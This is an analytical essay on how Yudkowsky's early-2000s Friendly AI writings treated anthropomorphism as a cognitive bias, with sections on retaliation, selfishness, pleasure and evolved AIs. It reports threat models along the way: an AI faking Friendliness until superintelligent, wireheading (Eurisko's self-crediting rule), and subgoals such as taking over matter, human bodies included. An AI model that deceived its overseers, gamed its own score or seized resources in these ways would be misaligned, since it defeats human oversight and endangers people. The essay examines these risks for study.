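# Anthropomorphism as a Diagnosed Bias in Early-2000s Writing on AI Risk

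## What it means to call anthropomorphism a bias

Anthropomorphism is expecting human properties, such as motives, emotions or limits of attention, in something that is not human. A person who predicts that future AI systems will resent having worked without pay and take revenge on humanity is anthropomorphising. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this prediction in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even though it roughly fits their own view that advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity. Vengefulness and a sense of fairness depend on particular circuitry in human brains. A machine could be very intelligent without that circuitry, so anyone who predicts a vengeful AI also needs to explain why it would have the circuitry or something with the same function.

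Yudkowsky has made this complaint since 2001, when he was working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a non-profit he had helped to found. Between 2001 and 2008, besides criticizing individual predictions, he and others around the institute argued that people misjudge AI because they unknowingly give it human motives. They called this a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic error of judgment with a direction and a mechanism.

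GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong, defines anthropomorphism as an error. Psychologists tend to use the word more neutrally. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) defines it as a tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to the behaviour of nonhuman agents. The neutral sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether a given case of anthropomorphism is a mistake.

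### The main texts

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length document that the institute published on 15 June 2001, gave the diagnosis its first long treatment. Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI" to mean advanced AI that benefits people and does not harm them. "Friendly" describes how the system behaves and does not imply a copy of the human instincts for friendship. He worried enough that readers, and he himself, would forget this distinction that he refused to call an AI "he" or "she" even for convenience. He found "it" too ambiguous in long sentences, so he borrowed the pronouns "ve", "vis" and "ver" from a Greg Egan novel.

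In 2006 Yudkowsky drafted two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* covers AI, and its companion surveys experimental work on human error. In *Two draft papers*, his announcement to several mailing lists, Yudkowsky (2006) called the AI chapter the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from the 2001 text to it. So where the two texts differ, the 2008 chapter is the better guide to what he wanted to defend by then.

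In 2001 Yudkowsky called anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists". Yudkowsky (2006) used a more technical term in the draft of the AI chapter, heading the opening section "Anthropomorphic bias", and urged readers to begin with the companion chapter on cognitive biases. He also wrote that cognitive biases are settled science, which a writer need only quote, while AI is not. But the companion chapter has no section on anthropomorphism. It covers the standard biases from the psychology of judgment, and the case for counting anthropomorphism among them rests on what he says in the AI chapter.

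### What a claim of bias has to supply

The companion chapter illustrates what justifies calling the standard cases biases. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) begins with a question that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put to people in 1973: is a random word of three or more letters from an English text more likely to start with R or to have R as its third letter? Most people wrongly say that it is more likely to start with R. Anyone can check the answer by counting words, so there is a standard of correct judgment. The errors also run in the same direction, and the availability heuristic explains why: people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, and "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park".

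Showing that anthropomorphism is a bias requires a standard of correct judgment, evidence that people depart from it in a consistent direction, and a mechanism that produces the departure.

Calling a judgment biased requires a standard of correctness, which is hard to establish. Even with countable things, psychologists have had to work to show that their subjects were making a mistake and not answering a slightly different question. Yudkowsky retells an experiment with a die that has four green faces and two red. Students bet on a sequence and won $25 if it turned up somewhere in twenty rolls. The three options included RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green roll in front, so it can never turn up without the shorter one. Of 125 students, 65% still chose the longer sequence, which contains a larger share of green and so looks more like the die. Since they were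 betting real money on a plain outcome, it is difficult to argue that they had misread the word "probable".

Nobody could run that kind of check on beliefs about superhuman AI in 2001, because no superhuman AI existed. One substitute is to argue from general principles about which properties a mind must have and which are peculiar to humans, which is most of what Yudkowsky does. This works only if the principles are sound. Another is to compare people's judgments with their own stated beliefs, as Justin Barrett and Frank Keil did in a 1996 study, cited by Yudkowsky, of how people think about God. A conflict between the two shows that something has gone wrong, but doesn't necessarily identify the mistake.

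It also matters whether the standard applies to the conclusion or to the reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares call the argument from unpaid work invalid but accept that its conclusion, an AI that turns on humanity, may well be correct. The argument would remain invalid even if a vengeful AI appeared. But if the same inference kept correctly predicting how AI systems turned out, its success would need an explanation.

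Yudkowsky's evidence in 2001 that these errors lean in one direction was largely his own experience of arguing with people. The list of frequently asked questions at the back of the 2001 text draws on years of mailing-list discussion, and many of the questions reflect an expectation that AIs will be selfish, feel something like pain and pleasure, or put their own goals ahead of humanity's. This is suggestive, but the sample is limited to people who chose to argue with Yudkowsky.

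People also make the opposite error and underestimate machines. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him, because a machine would always be a mere tool without intuition or imagination. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in a match in 1997. Yudkowsky and Soares call this error mechanomorphism, which means expecting an AI to behave like a simple, literal machine. They argue that mechanomorphism and anthropomorphism both come from assuming that a mind must work like a human one to work at all. That seems a fair reading of Kasparov, who thought that chess without human intuition had to be defective, but it is a little too convenient as a general defence. If crediting machines with too much humanity and with too little ability both count as support for the same theory, it is hard to say which pattern of mistakes would count against it.

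A mechanism needs evidence beyond the error it is supposed to explain. In an example from the companion chapter, people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate common ones. They judge that accidents kill about as many people as disease, when disease kills about sixteen times as many. Availability would explain this if people hear more about some deaths than others, so Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic tallied the deaths reported in two newspapers. The errors correlated with the slant of the reporting at 0.85 and 0.89.

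Yudkowsky explains anthropomorphism by evolution. Our ancestors dealt with no intelligent beings other than humans, so we predict other minds by instinct without sensing that these instincts work only on human ones. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns the distant past, and nobody can check it by counting, as Combs and Slovic did with newspaper coverage.

His claim about how the bias behaves is testable, at least in principle. He calls it "insidious", meaning that it operates without intent, without awareness and in spite of what the person knows. Some well-established biases are like this, including hindsight bias. In an experiment based on a real lawsuit, 24% of people who had not been told of a flood judged a city negligent for failing to guard against one. The figure was 57% among people who knew the flood had happened, and 56% among those who knew and had also been explicitly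 instructed to avoid hindsight. If anthropomorphism works the same way, telling people that an AI is not human will do little to stop them reasoning as if it were.

### What psychology had to offer

The best-known theory of why people see humanlike agents everywhere came from the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie, who developed it from 1980 onwards to explain religion. As Westh (2011) summarises it in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, the theory holds that human perception leans towards finding humans because other humans mattered more to our ancestors than anything else around them. A frog similarly treats a moving dot as a fly. This tendency produces many false alarms, but mistaking a boulder for a bear does little harm, whereas failing to recognise a bear can be fatal.

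Suppose that missing a bear is a hundred times as bad as fleeing from a boulder. Then fleeing is the better choice whenever the chance of a bear is above 1 in 101. A walker who follows this rule could be wrong almost every time they flee and still be acting sensibly. So over-detection counts as a bias if the standard is accuracy, but not if it is survival.

The same habit could do far more harm with AI. A false alarm about a boulder wastes a few seconds, but in the 2008 chapter Yudkowsky worries that researchers will build a powerful system in the mistaken belief that it will be friendly, which he regards as an obvious path to global catastrophe. Natural selection never had occasion to correct for that mistake.

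Westh thinks it is reasonable to doubt that a single process explains everything Guthrie's theory covers, which includes faces in clouds, talking animals in cartoons and people kicking the door they have just walked into. Barrett and the anthropologist Pascal Boyer narrowed the theory to a specific mechanism for detecting agents. Westh accepts that people attribute agency on very slight cues, but points out that nobody had shown in a controlled setting that the mechanism is overactive, meaning that it responds to ambiguous evidence or to none. Boyer had added that jumping at a boulder that looks like a bear helps only if one quickly stops believing it is a bear.

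Barrett and Boyer's distinction between noticing an agent and working out what it is like matters more for AI. Guthrie's boulder is a mistake of noticing, whereas someone who expects an AI to want revenge may be right that it is an agent but wrong about what it wants. The most persuasive part of Guthrie's theory, the idea that false alarms do little harm, therefore gives only indirect support to Yudkowsky's diagnosis. The diagnosis requires a theory of the second stage that explains why people fill in the details of an unfamiliar mind with human ones.

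The psychologist Linnda Caporael had come closer to this in a 1986 article on machines, *Anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism*. (She used "mechanomorphism" for the habit of describing people as machines; Yudkowsky and Soares use the word differently.) She treated anthropomorphism as a default set of assumptions that people fall back on when they have nothing better to go on.

Epley and his coauthors turned this sort of idea into a theory with predictions, but too late for Yudkowsky's 2006 drafts. Anthropomorphism is common but varies, and they try to predict when people will do it more and when less. In their account, people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes to mind easily and seems to apply, when they badly want to explain or predict the other agent's behaviour, and when they want company.

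The theory suggests that conditions for forecasting superhuman AI are close to the worst possible. Nobody has encountered such a system, so forecasters have little but their knowledge of humans to draw on, and they very much want to predict what it will do. But if knowledge of humans causes errors by filling a gap, then detailed knowledge of how a particular system works should reduce those errors. This account is more hopeful than the one the word "insidious" suggests, and the two predict different things about experts.

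### Older warnings in computing

Złotowski, Proudfoot and Bartneck (2013), in *More Human Than Human*, describe anthropomorphism as familiar since ancient times and still a strong influence on AI research. People in computing had warned each other about it for decades before Yudkowsky. Alan Turing remarked in a 1948 report that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our state of mind and training as on the thing itself. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords in what the user typed and turning the user's own phrases into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. In the same year the AI researcher Drew McDermott, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets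 Natural Stupidity*, accused his colleagues of fooling themselves with names. A programmer who labels a procedure "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be shown. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood.

Weizenbaum and McDermott were warning against crediting existing programs with minds they did not have. This mistake was easy to check, because one could open up ELIZA and find only keyword rules. Yudkowsky is writing about future systems that, by assumption, will be intelligent, perhaps far more so than people, and he warns against crediting them with the wrong kind of mind. Nobody can correct that mistake by reading the code, since nobody has written it yet, and a sceptic who says "it's only a program" does not address what kind of mind such a system would have.

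### Supergoals and subgoals

To explain what it would mean for an AI to want something without wanting it as a human does, Yudkowsky relies mainly on a distinction between supergoals and subgoals. He thinks that confusing them accounts for many of the mistakes in speculation about Friendly AI. A mind wants a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only because it serves another goal. His everyday example is the trip to work. A commuter opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, and goes to work to make money. If the keys are missing, the commuter takes the train, and opening the car door no longer matters.

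In the 2001 text he uses a small calculation to show how the value of a subgoal depends on its parent. A mind rates doing some action A at 23.75 and not doing it at 8.94, so A is worth the difference, 14.81. An event E that has an 83% chance of leading to A is then worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If something else changes and lowers A's value to 10.06, E's value falls to about 8.35, because E has no value of its own.

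The question Yudkowsky heard most often was whether a Friendly AI that is curious because curiosity helps it benefit people might come to find curiosity more interesting than benefiting people, and drop the original goal. He replies that the question makes sense about a human but is gibberish about an AI. If "interesting" refers to a glow of reward that strengthens certain thoughts, his design contains no such glow. If it just means "desirable", someone has to explain how the AI acquired a second measure of desirability and why it would use that measure to rewrite its goals.

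One objection to this kind of answer was that the AI would wire in an instinct for curiosity, because an instinct is quicker than working out each time whether curiosity is useful. Yudkowsky answers that the saving would be tiny on fast hardware. A wired-in drive would also keep operating in cases where it did harm, and an AI that judged the change by its existing supergoal would see that and decline to make it.

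In humans, means do turn into ends. Yudkowsky thinks there is no clear level at which to locate a person's supergoals, and describes the situation as a "godawful mess". So people who ask about curiosity taking over are describing something they know from their own experience, as one would expect from his diagnosis. His answer, though, is about one design, in which the designer gives subgoals no independent value. If an AI's subgoals did acquire independent value, he would call that a bug, and he expects the AI to be able to find it in its own code and want to fix it.

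## 2001: human instincts mistaken for features of every mind

Yudkowsky thinks the worry that curiosity might override an AI's other goals is one example of a mistake people make about AI in general. In "Beyond Anthropomorphism", a section of the 2001 text, he traces the mistake to instincts that evolved for dealing with other humans. These instincts, he writes, have "no built-in delimiters", so they don't switch off when the mind isn't human.

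This is what we would expect from his own account of evolution. A check on whether the other party was human would have had to evolve like any other trait, and it would have been useless to people who dealt only with humans. The claim is a little too strong, since hunters did have to predict how animals would behave. But animals do not argue, bargain or explain their plans, and an AI that did so would probably trigger our instincts for dealing with people.

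Conscious thought can make matters worse, because people build personal philosophies around human emotions and then use them to defend the instincts. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who believes that romantic love is the meaning of life and can immediately think of reasons why every AI will fall in love. He writes that nearly everyone agrees in the abstract that AIs will be alien, yet each particular difference still comes as a shock. He advises readers to form a clear picture of an alien AI before comparing it with a humanlike one, even if they feel sure that the first AIs will be humanlike in some way.

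### The punched AI

The main example is retaliation, which Yudkowsky chose because it is easy to explain and easy to recognise as human. When someone punches a man in the nose, his adrenaline rises and his hands form fists before he has thought about it. When someone punches a young AI in the nose, its attention shifts to an unexpected bad event, and that is all. To decide what to do next, the AI has to work out what caused the damage. Yudkowsky sets out the causal chain roughly as follows:

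1. The attacker has some further goal, which the AI does not know.
2. To serve that goal, she wants to damage the AI.
3. To damage the AI, she decides to punch it.
4. To punch it, she aims her fist at the AI's position.
5. The fist travels towards a point in space, and the AI's nose stays where it is.
6. The fist hits the nose.
7. The AI suffers damage.

To prevent a repeat, the AI has to pick one link "to blame" and change it. A very young AI knows nothing about the attacker's goals and directly controls only the position of its nose, so it concludes that it had better not stand there next time.

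Moving away stops working once the AI understands that people aim, since the attacker will aim her next punch at its new position. The AI could still try to block the blow, stop her from deciding to punch, or remove her motive for punching. Hitting her back is not an obvious way to do any of these, and on the face of it only damages a human, which the AI has no reason to want. Yudkowsky imagines the AI asking instead whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. When a programmer explains that the punch served no good purpose, the AI politely asks the attacker to stop wanting to punch it.

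The AI also lacks the idea of an enemy. Suppose it controls a city's traffic and needs at least 512 GB of memory to model congestion. Someone who hates the AI removes 1 GB, the closest equivalent to punching a human traffic controller. The AI can tell that this interferes with its work, but it has no obvious way to tell whether the person meant to harm the AI, its memory or the traffic. A human would instinctively assume the attack was personal, because humans see the world as full of persons with interests. For the AI, the line between itself and everything else may be no more special than the line between memory and disk space.

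An AI could learn part of what it is missing from games such as chess, in which whatever helps one player hurts the other. An AI that has played chess might notice that the attacker is behaving like an opponent. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a deep insight for an AI, although humans are born with it. The AI might then think of Tit for Tat, a strategy studied by Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. This would give the AI the idea of hitting back, but not a reason to do it. Hitting back is useful only if it changes what people do later, which requires potential attackers to consider how their victim will respond. So the AI needs to know some human psychology as well as game theory.

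Even then, hitting back may be a bad idea, because a crowd that would forgive a human for doing so might call for the AI's destruction. Yudkowsky thinks a Friendly AI should dodge or ask its programmers for help. One of them could then punch the attacker, which would deter her just as well and avoid the double standard.

He doesn't expect a real AI to be this naive, since it would have read many accounts of people hitting back. The example is meant to show how much knowledge lies behind a reaction that humans have without thinking. It assumes an AI designed to reason explicitly about causes from the beginning. An AI designed differently might acquire a habit of hitting back without going through any of these steps.

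### Why retaliation would stay a subgoal

An AI that worked all this out would have what Yudkowsky calls a retaliation logic, and would retaliate when, and only when, this served its goals. He gives several reasons why humans evolved a retaliation instinct instead, none of which applies to an AI.

The instinct to retaliate evolved long before general intelligence, so our ancestors could not have started by reasoning about deterrence. An automatic response can also evolve piece by piece, because part of one is already useful, whereas a belief such as "hitting back makes future attacks less likely" can't. Yudkowsky knew of no case in which genes store abstract beliefs. Neurons also fire only about 200 times a second, so a brain, even with trillions of connections working in parallel, has time for only a few steps in sequence and must prepare its responses in advance. He compares this with an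 AI running on thirty-two processors at two billion ticks a second. Each processor takes steps in sequence ten million times as fast as a neuron, so the AI could work out each time whether hitting back would help.

A built-in reflex for retaliation involves the same trade-off as a wired-in instinct for curiosity. Yudkowsky puts the gain at between 0.01% and perhaps 1% of the response time, since most of the work lies in controlling the punch or composing a rebuke. In exchange, the AI would sometimes hit back when its own goals gave it reason not to. One can write the choice as a simple inequality. Let *s* be the value of the time saved on each occasion, *p* the chance that hitting back on that occasion would be a mistake, and *h* the harm if it is. The reflex is worth installing only if

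*s* > *p* × *h*.

If a mistaken blow does a million times as much harm as the saved time is worth, the AI should install the reflex only if fewer than one blow in a million would be a mistake.

The inequality can reverse for a habit that seldom does harm, and habits can form without anyone deciding on them. Elsewhere in the text, Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who asks an AI for the time every evening for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI, used to starting its answer with "six", replies "six-thirteen". Yudkowsky regards this as an ordinary malfunction, which an AI that understood it would try to prevent. He also expects many such harmless errors to turn up before a dangerous one, giving programmers some warning.

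### The general argument

Yudkowsky uses retaliation to stand for any human drive that people expect AIs to have. His general argument has four steps:

1. Human drives such as the urge to hit back are complex functional adaptations, meaning evolved traits made of many interdependent parts.
2. Traits of this kind develop only where particular selection pressures favour the parts, usually over a very long time.
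3. Source code has no such history, and the parts will not assemble themselves in it.
4. So an AI will not have the drive unless someone builds it in or recreates the pressures that produced it.

He compares the alternative to pizza growing on palm trees. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the Singularity Institute's ideas, has the same line about pepperoni pizza.

The biology comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. When a reader asked what evidence there was for moral traits common to all humans, someone on the SL4 mailing list referred him to their essay "The Psychological Foundations of Culture". The central point, which they make in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, is that complex adaptations can work reliably only if nearly everyone has the genes for them, however much people differ in other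 ways. This is because a complex adaptation needs many genes, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If an adaptation needed ten gene variants, and each occurred independently in half the population, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024) would have the full set.

This helps explain why people would mistake a human drive for a feature of all minds, since everyone they have ever met has it. But it is a claim about how traits spread within a species and has no direct bearing on software. The argument about software depends on the third step, which could fail if a drive turned out to be simpler than it looks, or if something other than natural selection could put its parts together.

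Yudkowsky considers one such possibility, that humanlike motives might simply emerge in any sufficiently complex system. He had seen people use "emergence" to justify any prediction they liked. Known selection pressures already explain why humans have these motives, so he asks anyone who expects the same motives to emerge in an AI to describe specifically how. That seems a fair demand, though he admits that people who take what he calls cheap shots at Friendliness may still be right.

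### Selfishness

Yudkowsky's most important example is selfishness. He uses the word for an observer-centred goal system, a set of goals built around the welfare of whoever holds them. Because natural selection acts mainly on individuals, human goals have much the same structure in everyone, with a variable "I" that each person replaces with their own name.

A Friendly AI would have no such variable. As a metaphor for its morality, Yudkowsky writes that if someone pointed at the AI and said "Look at that!", it would turn round to see what was behind it. A young AI would not understand a question about its own welfare. An older one would understand the question but would not find its own welfare a persuasive reason to do anything. A Friendly AI would still maintain its hardware and improve its code, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky looks after his computer. Many of his plans depend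 on the computer, but he does not value its welfare for its own sake.

Yudkowsky answers the objection that a mind naturally values itself because it is the thing doing the valuing. If that were so, he argues, an AI's goal system would come to value itself, and it is only one of the AI's components. Humans, however, value the whole person, which is what reproduces. This is good evidence that natural selection shaped human selfishness, but it doesn't rule out other ways for a system to end up protecting itself.

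He found that people had great trouble accepting this point, because they kept imagining the AI as a human who had given up self-interest and might relapse. On his account, an AI has nothing to relapse into, because evolution or a programmer has to add selfishness. He also strongly opposed adding it on purpose, because other instincts limit human selfishness, whereas an AI whose only supergoal was its own value would be selfish in the way a bacterium is.

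### Pleasure and pain

People often told Yudkowsky that any superintelligence would maximise its own pleasure because nothing else would be rational. He answers that pain does three jobs in humans, and that an AI could do all of them by reasoning. Pain makes people less likely to repeat a mistake, warns them of damage and forces them to pay attention. An AI that gets distracted while crossing a room and slips on a banana peel can give more weight to its mental rules for watching the floor and less to the ones that distracted it. If it has broken a toe, it can keep weight off the toe because a worse break would make it harder to cross rooms in future. Animals needed an automatic system because they lacked the general intelligence to do this.

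A more sophisticated version of the objection, which does not mention feelings, is that any system with goals needs some indicator of whether it has achieved them, and the indicator might become the real goal. This is usually called wireheading, after the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centre. For example, an AI might fill solar systems with memory to store an ever larger count of its successes. Yudkowsky asks why the process would stop there, since if the count can replace the goal, the AI's belief about the count should be able to replace the count. His main reply is that an AI judges possible futures by its current goals, so it would see a future with an enormous count and no real achievements as a breakdown.

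Yudkowsky quotes a real case that looked much like wireheading. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, could rewrite its own rules for making discoveries. One rule soon earned nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever a promising new conjecture appeared, the rule listed itself among the discoverers. He eventually had to put some of the code where the rest of the program could not change it.

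Eurisko fell into wireheading without having evolved a love of pleasure, so people who worried about the problem were not merely projecting a human weakness onto machines. Yudkowsky accepts that the problem is real and calls it the oldest in Friendly AI. He thinks Eurisko fell into it because it was too unintelligent to foresee the results of its changes, and that a moderately mature AI would recognise them as harmful. But this holds only if the AI's goals concern the outside world and not its own score. The objectors were wrong to explain wireheading by human psychology, but designers would still need to give an AI the right kind of goals to prevent it.

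### Self-serving beliefs, markets and rebellion

Human beliefs also tend to favour the believer. To explain why, Yudkowsky describes four equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe:

- The first admits to wanting the perks.
- The second wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else.
- The third also wants to serve the tribe, and sincerely but wrongly expects to do far better than the others.
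- The fourth wants the perks and lies about expecting to do better.

The third candidate wins, because the first offers voters nothing, the second has no promise to make, and the tribe's members are good at detecting lies like the fourth's. Over many generations, such contests favour people who honestly overrate themselves. An AI has no such history, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of a randomly chosen tadpole as in its own favour, though he concedes that a malfunction inside an AI is more likely to involve some part of the AI than a tadpole.

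Yudkowsky points out that AIs with a shared goal can give more resources to the best thinkers if that gets better results. They can even trade with one another as if they were selfish. Some of his readers had expected selfish AIs to outcompete Friendly ones, as capitalist economies had outcompeted communist ones, because they pictured Friendly AIs sharing everything equally while competition among selfish AIs sent resources to the most efficient. Humans need markets because they are selfish to begin with, and any economy that ignores this works badly. Friendly AIs could use markets or any other arrangement that worked, whereas selfish AIs would be limited to arrangements that left each of them better off.

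Yudkowsky treats rebellion most briefly. He argues that for millions of years tribal politics did much to decide who got food and mates, so our ancestors evolved to notice exploitation, resent low status and replace the chief when they could. An AI would not have this resentment. If its Friendliness failed, it might do things that people would call hostile, but it would not be rebelling against its masters. Yudkowsky called the idea of rebellion "just plain silly" in the contents list in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, his April 2001 announcement of the draft, and an "absurdity" in the section's title in the final text.

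### A reason for hope

Most of these arguments address people who fear that AIs will turn on their makers, and Yudkowsky means to encourage them. He writes that what is true of retaliation is true of human drives in general, and that this is "one of the only reasons why Friendliness is possible at all". If every mind were selfish by nature, programmers would have to suppress that selfishness indefinitely in a system that was growing more intelligent and could rewrite itself, which he considers hopeless. But they can leave selfishness out if it is optional. *What is Friendly AI?* compares forcing an AI to be good to charging a supposedly locked door at full speed and finding it ajar.

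The diagnosis therefore affects how designers should build AI. Yudkowsky criticises what he calls the adversarial attitude, in which designers imagine a resentful servant and keep adding safeguards to restrain it. He thinks most such safeguards come too late, because the designers have already lost once an AI no longer wants to be Friendly. He still supports safeguards against malfunctions, such as an error caused by radiation striking a memory chip. He expects a Friendly AI to help build them, since it too would want to prevent an unfriendly successor.

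None of this was meant to show that AI is safe. Yudkowsky says that Hollywood has taught people to worry about the wrong things. *What is Friendly AI?* also warns against assuming that AIs will have good human traits, because designers who assume this won't make the effort to build those traits in. The argument from complex adaptations gives no more reason to expect sympathy than spite in an AI that wasn't designed to have it. An AI traffic controller whose only goal was to keep cars moving might start running over pedestrians, because nothing in its goal made this bad.

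In a June 2002 mailing-list message answering a reader's questions, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he had written *Creating Friendly AI* to answer the question of how to ensure that an AI turns out equally good whoever programs it. He said the text also happens to offer some answers to whether AIs will turn on us, but calming that fear was not its main purpose.

### Reasons without instincts

An AI could lack an instinct to do something and still have a good reason to do it. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, an exchange on a futurist mailing list, one participant predicted that an AI would soon understand how markets work and offer to solve people's problems in return for more processing power and autonomy. His opponent called this seriously over-anthropomorphic and asked where the desire for independence would come from. The first participant answered that any higher intelligence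 is curious, as dolphins and apes are, and would want to leave its "jar" when it reached the limits. This answer is weak because it again generalises from evolved animals. He could have said that more processing power is useful for almost any goal.

Yudkowsky describes a conversation he had repeatedly. He would explain that an AI won't have some human instinct, and the other person would reply that the instinctive behaviour is useful, so the AI will adopt it anyway. Yudkowsky agrees that the behaviour may be useful, but says it would be only a subgoal, so a Friendly AI would never adopt it at the expense of Friendliness. This is a good answer for an AI that is already Friendly, but an AI with some other supergoal could still do harm without the instinct.

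Yudkowsky makes the same concession more openly when he discusses friendship. Some people thought the only safe course was to treat AIs well so that they would treat us well in return. He agrees that getting along with one's approximate equals is a sensible subgoal for any mind, including a Friendly AI, a selfish AI, and AIs that want to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. Each, if intelligent enough, would work out the value of alliances for itself.

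But human friends also stay loyal when they gain nothing by it. Yudkowsky suspects that this loyalty evolved because people who dropped their friends too readily lost some who would have been useful later, and because others prefer allies who will stand by them. An AI would have no such loyalty unless someone gave it some. Without it, the AI would have a reason to cooperate only while it was too weak to wipe out humanity. Its good behaviour during this period would be very weak evidence of its intentions, since even an AI that wanted to exterminate people would behave well.

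Programmers could try to create an AI that stays friendly forever if people are kind to it while it is weak. Yudkowsky doubts that this would be any easier than making it friendly unconditionally, and it would add risks. For instance, an AI that was a loyal ally but not Friendly might give humanity 1% of the galaxy and keep the rest.

Later in the text, Yudkowsky lists other subgoals that serve a wide range of supergoals, including self-improvement, usually survival, and turning all the matter in the solar system, human bodies included, into computing hardware. He insists that such subgoals have no "magical power" to override a Friendly supergoal, but he expects them in an AI whose Friendliness has failed catastrophically. He also thinks a mature AI in this condition would probably realise that it and its programmers were now at odds. Its best plan would be to pretend to be Friendly until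 it became superintelligent.

An outside observer would find this hard to tell from a secret rebellion. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the AI would be resentful, but he predicts much of the same conduct. The difference still matters in practice, because better treatment might satisfy a resentful servant but would not change the goals of an AI that needed the solar system for something else. Resentful people also sometimes lash out when they are bound to lose, which gives others some warning, whereas an AI following the plan he describes would wait until it could win.

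### What if AIs evolve?

The general argument does not apply to AIs produced by the same selection pressures that shaped humans. Some people who argued with Yudkowsky claimed that evolution was the only way to build an AI, so AIs would end up with human instincts. He replied that he had no plans to use evolution, and that even if someone did, they would have to duplicate the pressure that produced a particular human instinct to get that instinct in an AI.

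He illustrates this with a program that evolves by playing chess. Someone makes many copies of an AI, changes them at random, keeps the best players and repeats. Losing at chess is the only thing that ever threatens the AI's code or memory. It would therefore evolve an instinct to protect its pawns but none to protect its memory, although people tend to assume that anything that evolves will acquire a survival instinct. A desire to reproduce wouldn't help the AI either, since it can reproduce only by winning. Whatever goals it started with, its only goal would eventually be to win at chess.

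Other human traits would need much more elaborate conditions. To breed AIs with self-serving beliefs, Yudkowsky writes, one would need social competition and cooperation, politics in which AIs could lie or tell the truth, and some equivalent of a face that revealed what they believed. Nobody would set all this up by accident. He also considers starting from an AI that is already Friendly and breeding it for its scores on a set of problems. That AI would already be trying its best, because better AIs serve its Friendly goals, so a selfish variant would have no advantage.

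Still, Yudkowsky could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe. Blind selection gradually destroys anything the test does not measure, which could easily include Friendliness. He also worried that evolutionary projects might have ten times the funding and hardware of their rivals. So his reply is that evolved AIs would probably be dangerous without being much like humans.

Critics of anthropomorphism could overlook their own exception for evolved minds. In May 2001, Damien Sullivan joked on a mailing list that if he were an evolved AI he might not thank his creators, who had promised him an improvement on the human condition and left him as badly designed as they were. Although Sullivan had specified an evolved AI, Corbin (2001) replied that this was a very common error and that, as Yudkowsky often said, emotions like these do not occur unless someone designs them or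 they evolve.

Yudkowsky's reply is most convincing for traits such as resentment, which plausibly need a long and peculiar history, and less convincing for selfishness. He himself writes that, for evolution, a focus on the observer is the simplest mechanism and the first to appear. If so, selfishness might need little more than a setting in which systems that look after themselves leave more copies. The chess program avoids this only because the experimenter decides which AIs get copied.

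Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, later argued that such a setting already exists. According to *The selfish machine*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about his paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans*, he believes that competition among companies and militaries is subjecting AI systems to natural selection and will make them selfish. This would not require anyone to recreate the conditions of human evolution. The outcome would depend on what makes some systems spread more than others. If buyers choose the systems that serve them best, and can tell which ones do, selection could favour service, much as the chess tournament favours good chess. If systems can also spread by making themselves hard to replace, selection would favour those that do.

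## 2006 to 2008: how the catastrophic-risk chapter explained the error

The 2001 text goes through human drives one at a time and argues that an AI would lack each of them unless someone put it there. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky says less about particular drives and more about how people come to make the mistake. He begins with AI researchers' reputation for promising too much. He doesn't think the difficulty of AI can explain it, because building a star out of hydrogen is difficult too, and astronomers have no history of promising to build one. He instead asks why people so easily believe that they understand AI, and anthropomorphism is part of his answer.

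The chapter printed in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) differs in places from the draft of 31 August 2006. The draft called anthropomorphic bias "insidious" and described cognitive biases as settled science, but neither remark appears in the printed introduction or the section on anthropomorphism. The printed text therefore makes a slightly weaker claim about how closely anthropomorphism resembles the biases psychologists had already measured. Yudkowsky may simply have been cutting for length.

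### Why people overlook what they share

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that people stop noticing anything that never varies. He then argues, following Tooby and Cosmides, that the most complicated parts of human nature hardly vary.

He supports this by calculating how many people would have a trait that needs ten genes. If half the population carried each gene, only 1 person in 1,024 would have the full trait. If 90% carried each gene, about 35% would have it, and if 99% did, about 90% would.

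The same calculation shows why such a trait couldn't spread all at once. If each of the ten genes were at 50%, a gene that helps only alongside the other nine would benefit one carrier in 512, and selection would barely favour it. The genes have to spread in order. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone, and once almost everyone has it, gene B, which depends on A, becomes reliably useful too. Yudkowsky compares this to a fur coat, which is an advantage only where cold weather is a regular problem; gene A is likewise part of the environment that makes gene B useful. By the time the whole trait works, individuals vary only in its details, so one robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings.

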